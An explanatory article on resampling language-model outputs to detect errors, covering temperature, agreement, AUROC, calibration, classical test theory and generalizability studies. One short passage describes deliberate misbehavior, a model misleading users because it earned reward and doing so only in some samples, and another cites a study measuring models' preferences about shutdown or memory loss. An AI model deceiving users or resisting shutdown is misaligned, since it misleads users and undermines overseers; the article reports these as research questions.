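# Resampling model outputs to detect errors and unsafe behavior

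## What repeated answers are supposed to reveal

A large language model is a program that continues text, building its answer to a prompt piece by piece. Most systems choose the pieces partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Each output is called a *draw*, and taking several draws from one model on the same prompt is called *resampling*. Researchers use resampling as an easy test of whether to trust an answer. They measure *agreement*, the share of draws that give the most common answer, and trust that answer more when agreement is high. The test doesn't require an answer key or access to the model's inner workings.

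*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which resampling works well. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. A reader who saw only one of these answers would have had no particular reason to doubt it, but a reader who saw all three would know that at least two were wrong without looking anything up.

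### How a model produces a draw

Models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

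where T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly the high scores dominate. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case: a customer-service system with four possible next steps, each treated as a single token, and scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Only the temperature changes from column to column.

| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
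|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask a question | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

To pick a token, the software lays these probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number, and takes the token whose stretch contains that number. The system looks up the order in about 64 percent of draws at temperature 1 and 87 percent at temperature 0.5. An agreement figure therefore means little without the temperature, because the same model with the same scores produces much more consistent output at 0.5 than at 2. Many systems also drop the least likely tokens before drawing, keeping either a fixed number of top tokens (top-k) or just enough of them to reach a set total probability (top-p).

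The chosen token is then added to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again. Small differences grow because once two draws differ at one token, every later token depends on different preceding text. If an answer is 200 tokens long and the most likely token at each step has a 99 percent chance, only about 13 percent of draws will choose the most likely token at every step (0.99 to the power 200). Almost any two long answers will therefore differ somewhere in their wording, so a useful comparison has to focus on the final answer or the meaning.

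At temperature zero, the software normally picks the top-scoring token every time instead of sampling at random, but two runs can still differ. Hydari and Iqbal, drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, explain that a provider's servers process many users' prompts in batches, and that the batch size can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the answer continues from that token. Random sampling, on the other hand, produces the same output each time if the random seed, software and numerical conditions are all fixed.

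In much of the older research, the experimenter sets the temperature. Vendors have largely removed that control from the newest commercial models, so anyone resampling them mostly has to accept the randomness the vendor supplies. Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Fable 5.2. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* model card allows temperature only to be set to 1.0 or left out. *gpt 6 astra*, a guide from LiteLLM, which makes software for calling models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a temperature setting while its reasoning is on.

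Whatever the sampling settings, repeated samples estimate only how the model distributes probability over possible answers. Drawing a conclusion about the world from that distribution requires a further argument.

### From scatter to error

A model "knows" an answer, as shorthand, when training has left most of the probability on the right one. Otherwise, the model still has to produce something, and the probability spreads over plausible answers, which for a birthday means several hundred dates. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) state the basic inference in *Why Don't You Know?*, which is that a model answers consistently when it knows the answer and gives a variety of answers when it does not. Disagreement among sampled answers is therefore a sign of error.

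Kalai and colleagues trace models' tendency to guess when they don't know the answer to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns from a vast body of text, and some facts in it, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern the model could use to infer them. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the resulting model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. In the second stage, developers refine the model largely to do well on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than abstaining. Because the model states guesses as fluently as facts, a reader can't tell them apart from a single answer.

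For reasoning problems, treating agreement among answers as evidence of correctness requires another premise. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) hypothesizes that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. This is plausible because a problem usually has many more possible wrong answers than right ones.

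Comparing repeated answers usually helps reveal errors, but it is least reliable when only a few answers are plausible. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The correct answer is 1. The disagreement would have signaled a possible error, but choosing the most common answer would still have given a wrong one. Disagreement is a weaker signal on yes-or-no questions, because a model guessing at random will give the same answer in two draws half the time.

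### Four things that can lie behind an answer

The inference above treats disagreement among answers as a sign of error. In practice, people also treat agreement as a sign of truth, which is much less reliable. To see why, we can separate the possible causes of an output and consider what pattern each would produce across repeated samples.

If a model knows the answer to a question, it should give the same correct answer each time, though the wording may vary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, a 2023 model from Meta. Asked which European country has fado as its national music, the model named Portugal in every sampled answer the paper prints for that question.

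Farquhar and colleagues define a *confabulation* as a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes says that the cancer drug sotorasib targets KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. For other questions, the model rarely gives the right answer. When they asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B what the protein STARD10 does, it described a different function in each sample. Resampling is well suited to detecting confabulations because they vary between samples by definition.

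By contrast, when a model learns a common misconception from its training text, it puts most of its probability on one wrong answer, and the draws agree. The result is a *self-consistent error*, a wrong answer with the same meaning in every draw. Farquhar and colleagues list systematic failures of reasoning as a separate mechanism, but these should produce much the same pattern, since a model that misapplies a rule in the same way each time also reaches the same wrong answer. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that consistency stays high in such cases although the model is wrong. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the warning to long reasoning, where many chains that look different can rest on one shared misconception.

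The remaining cause is deliberate misbehavior, in which the model gives a false or harmful output to serve a goal it acquired in training. For example, it may mislead a user because doing so earned reward. If the prompt reliably triggers this behavior, we would expect the same false answer every time. If the behavior appears only when the model's reasoning follows a certain path, we would expect it in a minority of samples, where it could be mistaken for an ordinary error. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not directly address models that systematically mislead the user.

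Two of the three failures, then, can produce answers as consistent as those that come from knowledge. As Kimia Hamidieh, a graduate student at MIT, says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, getting the same answer from ChatGPT over and over "doesn't mean the answer is necessarily correct". High agreement does make confabulation unlikely, but how reassuring that is depends on what share of a model's errors are confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues judged the share to be large, because a detector built only for these arbitrary errors outperformed rivals that could in principle catch other kinds as well. They tested LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and a 2026 model could easily make a different mix of errors.

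### When the draws differ and nothing is wrong

Answers can also vary for harmless reasons. A well-informed model asked to name an animal that lives in the desert may answer with a camel, then a scorpion, then a fennec fox. If there are ten equally good answers and the model gives each the same probability, each appears in about a tenth of the samples, and the agreement score is very low.

Goloburda and colleagues tested how much this matters. They took 539 questions that have several right answers and prepared three versions of each. The first asks for any one of the right answers. The second adds enough detail that only one answer is right. The third removes a key detail from the second, so that nobody could answer it without asking for clarification. They then ran sixteen methods of estimating uncertainty on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-2.5-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, none of which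 is a reasoning model. They scored each method on how well it picked out bad answers, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). A plain consistency measure scored 0.511 on the single-answer questions, 0.386 on the questions with several right answers, and 0.358 on a mix of single-answer and underspecified questions. All sixteen methods scored lower on the latter two sets than on the single-answer questions alone.

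A vague question can make a model's draws differ even when the model knows the facts. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some draws named Robert Borden, who served until July of that year, and others named Arthur Meighen, who succeeded him. In their experiments with Llama3-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, clarifying the questions that a helper model had labeled ambiguous sharply reduced the variation, but clarification did little where the model lacked the knowledge. Goloburda and colleagues saw the opposite pattern, in which the models often settled on one reading of a vague question, so the draws agreed even though the question allowed other readings.

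The two findings are compatible. An ambiguous question produces varied answers when the model interprets it differently across draws, and false agreement when the model interprets it the same way every time. Nan and colleagues examined only questions whose draws disagreed, so their sample excluded cases of false agreement.

### Two ways to grade a warning

Given all these complications, how good is agreement as a warning? Researchers mostly answer with two measures, which are easy to confuse.

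*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For example, suppose a model answers six questions, with ten draws each. Agreement is 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 on the three it gets right, and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 on the three it gets wrong. The wrong answer has lower agreement in eight of the nine possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. The exception is the wrong answer at 0.7 paired with the right one at 0.6. If the wrong answer at 0.7 were instead a self-consistent error with agreement of 1.0, it would tie with one right answer, which counts as half, and have higher agreement than the other two, which count as zero. This one change would lower the AUROC to 6.5/9, or 0.72.

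*Calibration* is how closely a model's rate of agreement across repeated draws matches its accuracy. Suppose a model gives its top answer in eight of ten draws on each of 100 questions. If it is well calibrated, about 80 of those answers should be right. If only 60 are, agreement overstates accuracy by 20 percentage points at that level. The *expected calibration error* is the average size of this gap across all agreement levels, weighted by the number of questions at each level.

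A detector can have a good AUROC and bad calibration, or the reverse. Halving every agreement score ruins the calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same. A detector that reports 60 percent for every question, on a test where the model is right 60 percent of the time, has perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5. On school mathematics problems, Nan and colleagues measured AUROCs for agreement of 0.891 with Llama3-8B-Instruct and 0.824 with GPT-4o. On factual questions taken from Google searches, the values were 0.745 and 0.693. Both models are well behind the current frontier.

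We have some reason to expect a model to be well calibrated after its first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues show that if scaling a model's higher probabilities up or down would improve its predictions of the training text, then training has not yet reached its optimum, so a well-trained model should have little of that error left. This argument doesn't cover the later stage of training. Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. When an answer is a single letter, the share of draws that give it at temperature 1 approaches the model's probability for that letter, so a distortion in the probabilities also distorts how often the draws agree.

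### A short history

Resampling first caught on as a way to get better answers. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 responses per question and returned the most common final answer, a method they named *self-consistency*. It raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5 to 74.4 percent on a set of school mathematics problems. They also noticed that agreement tracked accuracy, and suggested low agreement as a sign that the model "doesn't know". Their method needed answers that a program could match exactly. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, extended the idea to free text by grouping responses that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" no longer count as a disagreement. They then computed the entropy of the groups, which they called *semantic entropy*. Farquhar and colleagues later used that score to decide which questions a system should decline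 to answer. By 2026, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* was treating agreement as a control signal that can show when it is risky for a system to commit to an answer. Safety testers instead resample to count how often a model does something harmful, so one bad response in ten thousand may matter more to them than agreement among the rest.

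## What reliability theory says repetition can show

People who take the same test twice rarely get the same score, and psychologists have spent more than a century working out how far to trust such measurements. Their theory applies almost unchanged to repeated model outputs. It predicts how quickly repetition removes chance variation and explains why some mistakes remain no matter how many times the model is run.

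### The true score is only an average

*Classical test theory* splits every observed score X into two parts:

X = T + E

Here T is the *true score* and E is the random error on one occasion. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* (van der Ark, Emons and colleagues, 2026) defines both using a thought experiment in which one person takes the same test repeatedly under identical circumstances. The true score is the mean of all those scores, and the error on any occasion is that occasion's score minus the mean, so errors average zero by definition. The theory allows for some people's scores varying more than others'.

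Repeated tests of a person aren't independent, because people remember the questions. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld imagined brainwashing the person between sittings to solve this problem, as Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) recount in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*. Language models come close to this imagined case, since a new call with the same prompt normally carries no memory of earlier calls. If we score each answer 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the model's true score on a question is the probability that an answer is right. When that probability is 0.7, the error (the score minus the true score) is +0.3 for a right answer and −0.7 for a wrong one.

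The word "true" is misleading because, as Sijtsma and colleagues point out, true scores in this theory need not match the attribute a tester has in mind. If a bathroom scale reads two kilograms too heavy every morning, the extra two kilograms are part of the true score. Similarly, a model that gives the same wrong answer in every draw has a true score of 0 on that question and a measurement error of 0 each time.

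### What averaging improves

*Reliability* compares the two parts across a whole set of people or questions. True scores and errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the observed scores, and reliability is the true part's share:

ρ = σ²(T) / [σ²(T) + σ²(E)]

A reliability of 1 means that all the differences between scores would come back if we repeated the test, and 0 means that none would. Averaging k independent draws leaves the true scores alone and divides the error variance by k. Substituting σ²(E)/k for σ²(E) gives the *Spearman–Brown formula*:

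ρₖ = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If one draw has a reliability of 0.40, the average of two has 0.57 and the average of ten has 0.87. These values come from the Spearman–Brown formula, which also describes how reliability rises when a tester adds questions to a test. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* (2024) proves that the reliability of randomly assembled tests approaches 1 at this rate even if the questions measure many unrelated things. High reliability is therefore not evidence that a test measures only one thing, or that it measures what the tester intended.

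Random error also hides real relationships. Suppose we want to know how well a score X tracks a criterion Y that we can measure perfectly. The errors in X have nothing to do with Y, so they only dilute the correlation:

corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √ρ

This weakening is called *attenuation*. Since corr(T, Y) can't exceed 1, the observed correlation can't exceed √ρ. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) gives the example of a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40. Its scores can't correlate above about 0.63 (√0.40) with even a perfectly measured criterion. This limit follows from the fact that reliability equals the squared correlation between observed and true scores. De la Torre, Sijtsma and Kreitchmann (2026) use the same fact to connect different kinds of test in *Revisiting reliability and measurement precision*.

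Repetition raises √ρ but does not change corr(T, Y), which concerns *validity*, the degree to which a measurement reflects what we use it to judge. Lin compares this to putting a clinical thermometer in boiling water. It gives the same maximum reading every time, but we learn very little from that reading about how hot the water is.

### A hundred questions

In an invented example, a model answers the same 100 questions many times. It always gets 70 right, always gives the same wrong answer to each of another 10, and gets each of the remaining 20 right half the time. Its average accuracy is 80 percent.

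| Questions | Chance that a draw is right | Squared distance from the average of 0.8 | Variance from draw to draw | Errors expected in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 10 |

The between-question variance is the average of the squared distances, weighted by the number of questions:

0.70 × 0.04 + 0.10 × 0.64 + 0.20 × 0.09 = 0.11

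Only the 20 unstable questions contribute to the within-question variance, which is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. One draw per question therefore has a reliability of 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.05) = 0.69. With ten draws, the within-question part shrinks to 0.005 and reliability rises to 0.11 / 0.115 = 0.96, which psychologists would call excellent.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It always gets 70 right, always gives the same wrong answer to 10, and has an even chance of being right on each of the other 20. In a single pass, we expect 20 errors, half of them on the 10 questions it always gets wrong, where repeated answers never disagree. Ten draws per question will almost certainly reveal the 20 unstable questions, since the chance of ten identical results on any one of them is about 0.2 percent. That leaves 80 questions with unanimous answers, of which 70 are right. Someone who trusts only unanimous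 answers will therefore be right 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for a single pass, but even a thousand draws would not raise that figure.

The AUROC has a ceiling too. If we use disagreement on each question to grade one further answer to it, the AUROC can't rise above about 0.69, because half of the wrong answers look exactly like most of the right ones. (It is a coincidence that this equals the reliability of one draw.)

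A psychologist wants to know how the questions differ, so the 0.11 is the signal and the 0.05 is noise to average away. An error detector works without an answer key, so it can't distinguish questions with high true scores from those with low ones. It can measure only whether the draws vary, so it uses the 0.05 as its signal.

High reliability can therefore make errors harder to detect by resampling. Right-or-wrong scores with an average accuracy of 80 percent always have a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so more variance between questions means less within them. The three models below are equally accurate.

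| How the model answers 100 questions | Reliability of one draw | Expected errors that never produce disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 80 always right, 20 always wrong | 1.00 | 20 of 20 |
| 70 always right, 10 always wrong, 20 right half the time | 0.69 | 10 of 20 |
| Every question right 80 percent of the time | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

Resampling detects no errors in the model with perfect reliability. With the zero-reliability model, every question eventually produces disagreement, so we can't use disagreement to choose which answers to check. But if we take enough draws, the most common answer to every question will be right, so choosing that answer, as self-consistency does, would remove the errors without our having to find them.

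### One facet at a time

Classical theory puts all chance variation into a single error term. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed *generalizability theory* in the 1960s and 1970s to divide that term by source. A *facet* is a condition of measurement that could have been different. For a language model, the facets include the random seed, the wording of the prompt, the day and the model itself.

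*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied the theory to essays by 30 learners of Chinese. Two human raters and seven AI raters, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored four essays from each learner. The learners were the object of measurement, and the writing tasks and raters were facets. Scores could differ because of the learner's ability, a hard task, a strict rater, or a combination such as one rater disliking one learner's style. The theory estimates a *variance component* for each source. Human raters were more reliable overall, and combining human and AI scores improved reliability.

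Estimating the components is called a generalizability study, or G study. A second step, the decision study or D study, uses them to predict how reliable a different design would be. If we put several wordings of each question to a model and take several draws on each wording, the prediction is

G = σ²(q) / [σ²(q) + σ²(qw)/n(w) + σ²(e)/(n(w) × n(d))]

Here σ²(q) is the variance between questions that holds for all wordings, σ²(qw) is the variance that depends on how a particular question is worded, and σ²(e) is the variance from draw to draw. The design uses n(w) wordings and n(d) draws per wording. G, the *generalizability coefficient*, is the reliability we would expect if we repeated the study with new wordings and draws.

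The 100-question example used one wording, so its between-question variance of 0.11 could contain both of the first two components. Suppose that 0.07 holds across wordings and 0.04 depends on the wording. Ten draws on one wording then give G = 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.04 + 0.005) = 0.61, and unlimited draws would raise G only to 0.64. Two draws on each of five wordings also take ten calls but give 0.84. The earlier figure of 0.96 is still correct, but it applies only to repeating the same questions in the same words.

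Independent draws on one prompt satisfy the theory's requirements for only one facet, the random seed. If we hold the other facets fixed by using one wording, one model and one day, any variance those choices cause becomes part of the apparent true score, and extra draws can't reduce it.

That hidden part can make up most of the total. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B, Hermes 3 70B, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Hung used five prompt formats, from a simple choice between two outcomes to a request for an exchange rate between them, and repeated each measurement five times. The main analysis excluded three models, including Claude, because they gave too few usable answers.

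In the remaining five formats, only 12.4 percent of the variance in preferences between models was consistent across formats. The other 87.6 percent depended on the particular combination of model, format and outcome. The generalizability coefficient was 0.348, and Hung estimates that a study would need about 38 formats to reach 0.80. With five formats, even unlimited repeats would raise the coefficient only to 0.41, calculated from Hung's percentages as 12.4 / (12.4 + 87.6/5).

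Grading by AI shows a similar pattern. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models assess 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The responses came from GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the uncertainty in the average safety score, and judges' disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7 percent. Variation between repeat calls contributed less than 0.5 percent. Repeat scores for individual responses varied noticeably, but this variation averaged out over the whole set, so repetition matters more for judging one response than for estimating an average.

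The predictions of a D study depend on estimates of variance components, and a small study estimates those poorly. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether a ranking of models by safety would stay the same if the benchmark changed, or the scaffold, which is the software that wraps a model and manages its prompts and tools. With five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, the coefficient was 0.251, with a 95 percent interval of 0.000 to 0.879. The projection of 0.51 for eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks is based on the same uncertain estimates.

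Even when a study varies every facet, averaging the results does not remove a mistake common to all the conditions. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, asked 16 models to rate teaching quality from transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, using several kinds of prompt. They compared the ratings with how much each teacher's students later learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15 percent of the error, and the models shared much of the rest. Hardy and Kim could measure that shared error because they had the students' results as an outside criterion. From the ratings alone, they would have learned mostly that the models agreed.

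### Misused coefficients

Researchers have begun to report reliability coefficients for language models. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested whether these coefficients can be read as grades for the model, using a judge whose errors were known. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points that the answer might or might not contain. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each point as present or absent. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers and was wrong about 4.72 percent of their points, nearly always by marking an absent point as present.

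The first coefficient, KR-20, estimates reliability from a single round of marking by measuring how strongly the items on a test correlate. It was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so Claude's figure doesn't show that it was a mediocre judge. Both figures mainly reflect how Zhu built the answers. The ten points had an average correlation of only 0.098 with one another, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to 0.52 whoever does the marking.

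In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72 percent and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 was 0.01 when the answers were about equally good and 0.68 when they varied widely. As with the three models with 80 percent accuracy, this happens because reliability is a share of variance, so it depends on how much the measured things differ.

*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports a similar contrast in real outputs. Five runs gave a coefficient of 0.96 for the number of brands that models recommended across 250 different questions, but 0.27 (interval 0.00 to 0.52) for Gemini's answers to five versions of one question about gifts. These corrected figures replace an earlier version's results from synthetic data. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method.

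Correlated errors can even raise a reliability coefficient. Sijtsma and colleagues restate a theorem that coefficient alpha never exceeds the true reliability if errors on different items are uncorrelated. KR-20 is the version of alpha for items scored right or wrong. Claude's errors tended to cluster in the same answers. Zhu calculated that KR-20 would have been about 0.47 if the same number of errors had been scattered independently, so the clustering raised it to 0.52.

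The study's other two statistics can be mistaken for the accuracy of a pass-or-fail decision. With a pass mark of five points, Claude's decisions were right 92.8 percent of the time, but the dependability index, a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, was 0.60. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.81, because it treats the ten points as a sample from a longer possible checklist and counts variation from that sampling as error. When computed on the correct verdicts, the two statistics fell to 0.54 and 0.78, so a flawless judge would score lower than Claude on both.

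In an earlier pilot, Zhu had a judge score 20 answers twice and got identical scores, so the correlation between the two runs was exactly 1. A judge that scored answers only by length would also get 1, so running the judge again would not have solved the problem. Zhu recommends rewording the judge's instructions instead. In a simulation of a judge whose scores change only when the wording changes, this gave an average coefficient of 0.865, although the estimates varied widely with only three wordings.

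Groh (2025), in *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*, explains algebraically why a repeated test can look too good. If true scores stay fixed but the errors in two sittings correlate, the correlation between the sittings is

r = ρ + (1 − ρ) × r(E)

where r(E) is the correlation between the errors. A measure with a reliability of 0.5 and an error correlation of 0.6 gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, which the usual conventions label "good". Strict classical theory would count the part of a mistake that recurs as true score, while Groh counts it as correlated error, but under either description it raises the correlation. A change in the true scores has the opposite effect. If they correlate at only 0.8 between sittings, a measure with a reliability of 0.9 appears to have 0.72. A vendor's unannounced update to a model could lower a coefficient in the same way.

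Lin's review describes several cases in which a model's stable answers showed less than they seemed to. At temperature zero, repeated answers agree almost perfectly, but users may rarely use that setting. A model that absorbed a bias from its training text will reproduce it each time it is tested, so the retest coefficient stays high. Researchers had also reported that GPT models showed human-like preferences in moral dilemmas, but Oh and Demberg found that relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of them. Repeating the original prompt could not have revealed this, because the labels would have stayed the same.

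Another mistake is to treat 1,000 completions from one model as answers from 1,000 independent participants, which Lin (2026) calls pseudoreplication in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. The completions give a precise estimate of how often that model gives a certain answer to that prompt, but they don't show how other models or people would answer. A confidence interval that treats each completion as a separate participant will be far too narrow for either purpose. Researchers can avoid this by deciding before the study what counts as one unit, then either averaging the completions within each unit or using a statistical model that accounts for their similarity.

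## Choosing how many draws to take and what to vary

Anyone who resamples a model must first choose a temperature, a number of draws and a set of prompts. These choices can affect the measured agreement between outputs as much as the model's knowledge does.

### Temperature

Changing the temperature to T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives one single-token answer a probability of 60 percent and another 40 percent. The first answer appears in 88 percent of draws at temperature 0.2 and in 98 percent at 0.1, so a tester would see nearly unanimous answers even though the original probabilities were close to even.

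High temperatures cause the opposite mistake. If a model assigns 90 percent probability to the right answer at temperature 1 and spreads the other 10 percent evenly over 100 alternatives, the right answer appears in only 23 percent of draws at temperature 2.

Temperature 1 leaves the model's computed probabilities unchanged, so it is the natural setting for estimating them, but it isn't always the best for catching errors. Kuhn and colleagues, using Meta's OPT models from 2022, got their highest AUROC at a temperature of 0.5. Lower temperatures made the answers more accurate and higher ones made them more varied, and detection worked best with some of both. To find out what users will see, a tester should use the product's own setting, which is often the only one a vendor now allows.

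Where the vendor allows a choice of temperature, sampling at several temperatures shows whether the winning answer depends on the setting. Suppose a model can begin its reasoning in three ways, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the second and third lead to the same answer. That shared answer appears in 60 percent of draws at temperature 1 and 53 percent at 0.5. At 0.25 it appears in only 39 percent and loses, and at zero it never appears. It makes sense to report agreement separately for each temperature, because a pooled figure doesn't describe any setting in actual use. An answer that wins at every temperature could still be a self-consistent error.

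### The number of draws

Agreement is a proportion, so its standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the value that unlimited draws would give) is approximately

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

where p is the agreement and n the number of draws. An agreement of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.13 with 10 draws and 0.06 with 50. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. If eight draws out of ten agree, a 95 percent interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from 0.49 to 0.94. With 40 out of 50 it runs from 0.67 to 0.89. Ten draws can therefore separate a model that is nearly certain from one that is guessing among many answers, but they can't separate 0.7 from 0.9.

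When every draw agrees, the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero. A model that gives its top answer 74 percent of the time will still produce ten identical answers in about one of every twenty sets of ten draws.

Small samples also make agreement look too high. The tester picks the most common answer after seeing the draws, so chance inflates that answer's share. If a model is split evenly between two answers, its average agreement is 75 percent with three draws, 62 percent with ten and 56 percent with fifty. A threshold chosen with ten draws per question therefore doesn't carry over to a system that takes three.

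### Prompts or draws

Someone with money for 1,000 calls could put 1,000 prompts to a model once each, or 50 prompts 20 times each. If the aim is to estimate an average, such as accuracy on a type of question, the second plan yields far less information, because draws on the same prompt tend to come out alike. Statisticians measure that likeness with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. It is the same quantity as the reliability of one draw. The *design effect* gives the resulting loss:

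design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of draws per prompt and ICC is the intraclass correlation. With 20 draws per prompt and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so 1,000 outputs carry about as much information as 1,000 / 10.5 ≈ 95 independent ones. The table shows the same calculation for other ways of allocating 1,000 calls, for a model with an average accuracy of 80 percent.

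| Prompts | Draws per prompt | Design effect | Equivalent independent draws | Standard error of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 5 | 3 | 333 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 | 182 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 20 | 10.5 | 95 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 50.5 | 20 | 9.0 |

A tester who ignored the clustering would report an error of 1.3 points in every row. Even unlimited draws on 50 prompts would be equivalent to only 100 independent draws (50/0.5).

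If prompts cost nothing, the best plan would be to take one draw on each of many prompts. But someone has to write the prompts and prepare the correct answers, so taking several draws per prompt can be more efficient. If a new prompt costs c times as much as a draw, the most efficient number of draws per prompt is √[c × (1 − ICC)/ICC]. With an ICC of 0.5 and prompts that cost 25 times as much as draws, this gives five draws per prompt.

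These calculations assume the prompts are sampled from a larger set that the tester cares about. They don't apply to deciding whether to trust the answer to one particular question, because draws on other questions reveal little about that one.

Draws can also be spread across different versions of each prompt. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, in 32 configurations that differed in wording, option order and the number of worked examples. The study measured how reliably one configuration shows which questions are hard for a given model. Reliability ranged from 0.04 to 0.65 across the models, which included some with 7 billion parameters. Averaging over all 32 configurations raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that performed above chance. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a model that only just reached 0.85 would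 have had a reliability of about 0.15 from a single configuration. More draws from one configuration would not have revealed how much the results depended on configuration, because the wording, option order and number of examples would have stayed the same.

### Duplicate draws

When answers are short, many draws are exact copies of earlier ones. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, took ten draws on each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google. When the answer was two to four tokens long, roughly 30 to 50 percent of the draws repeated an earlier one. For answers of eight tokens or more, about 17 percent did.

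These duplicates are useful to a tester who can see only the model's text. If eight of ten draws are "Canberra", the repetition is evidence that the model gives that answer a probability of about 80 percent, and deleting the copies would lose that evidence. But a tester who can read the model's token probabilities can learn the probability of "Canberra" from a single copy, and could use the other calls to find out what else the model might have answered.

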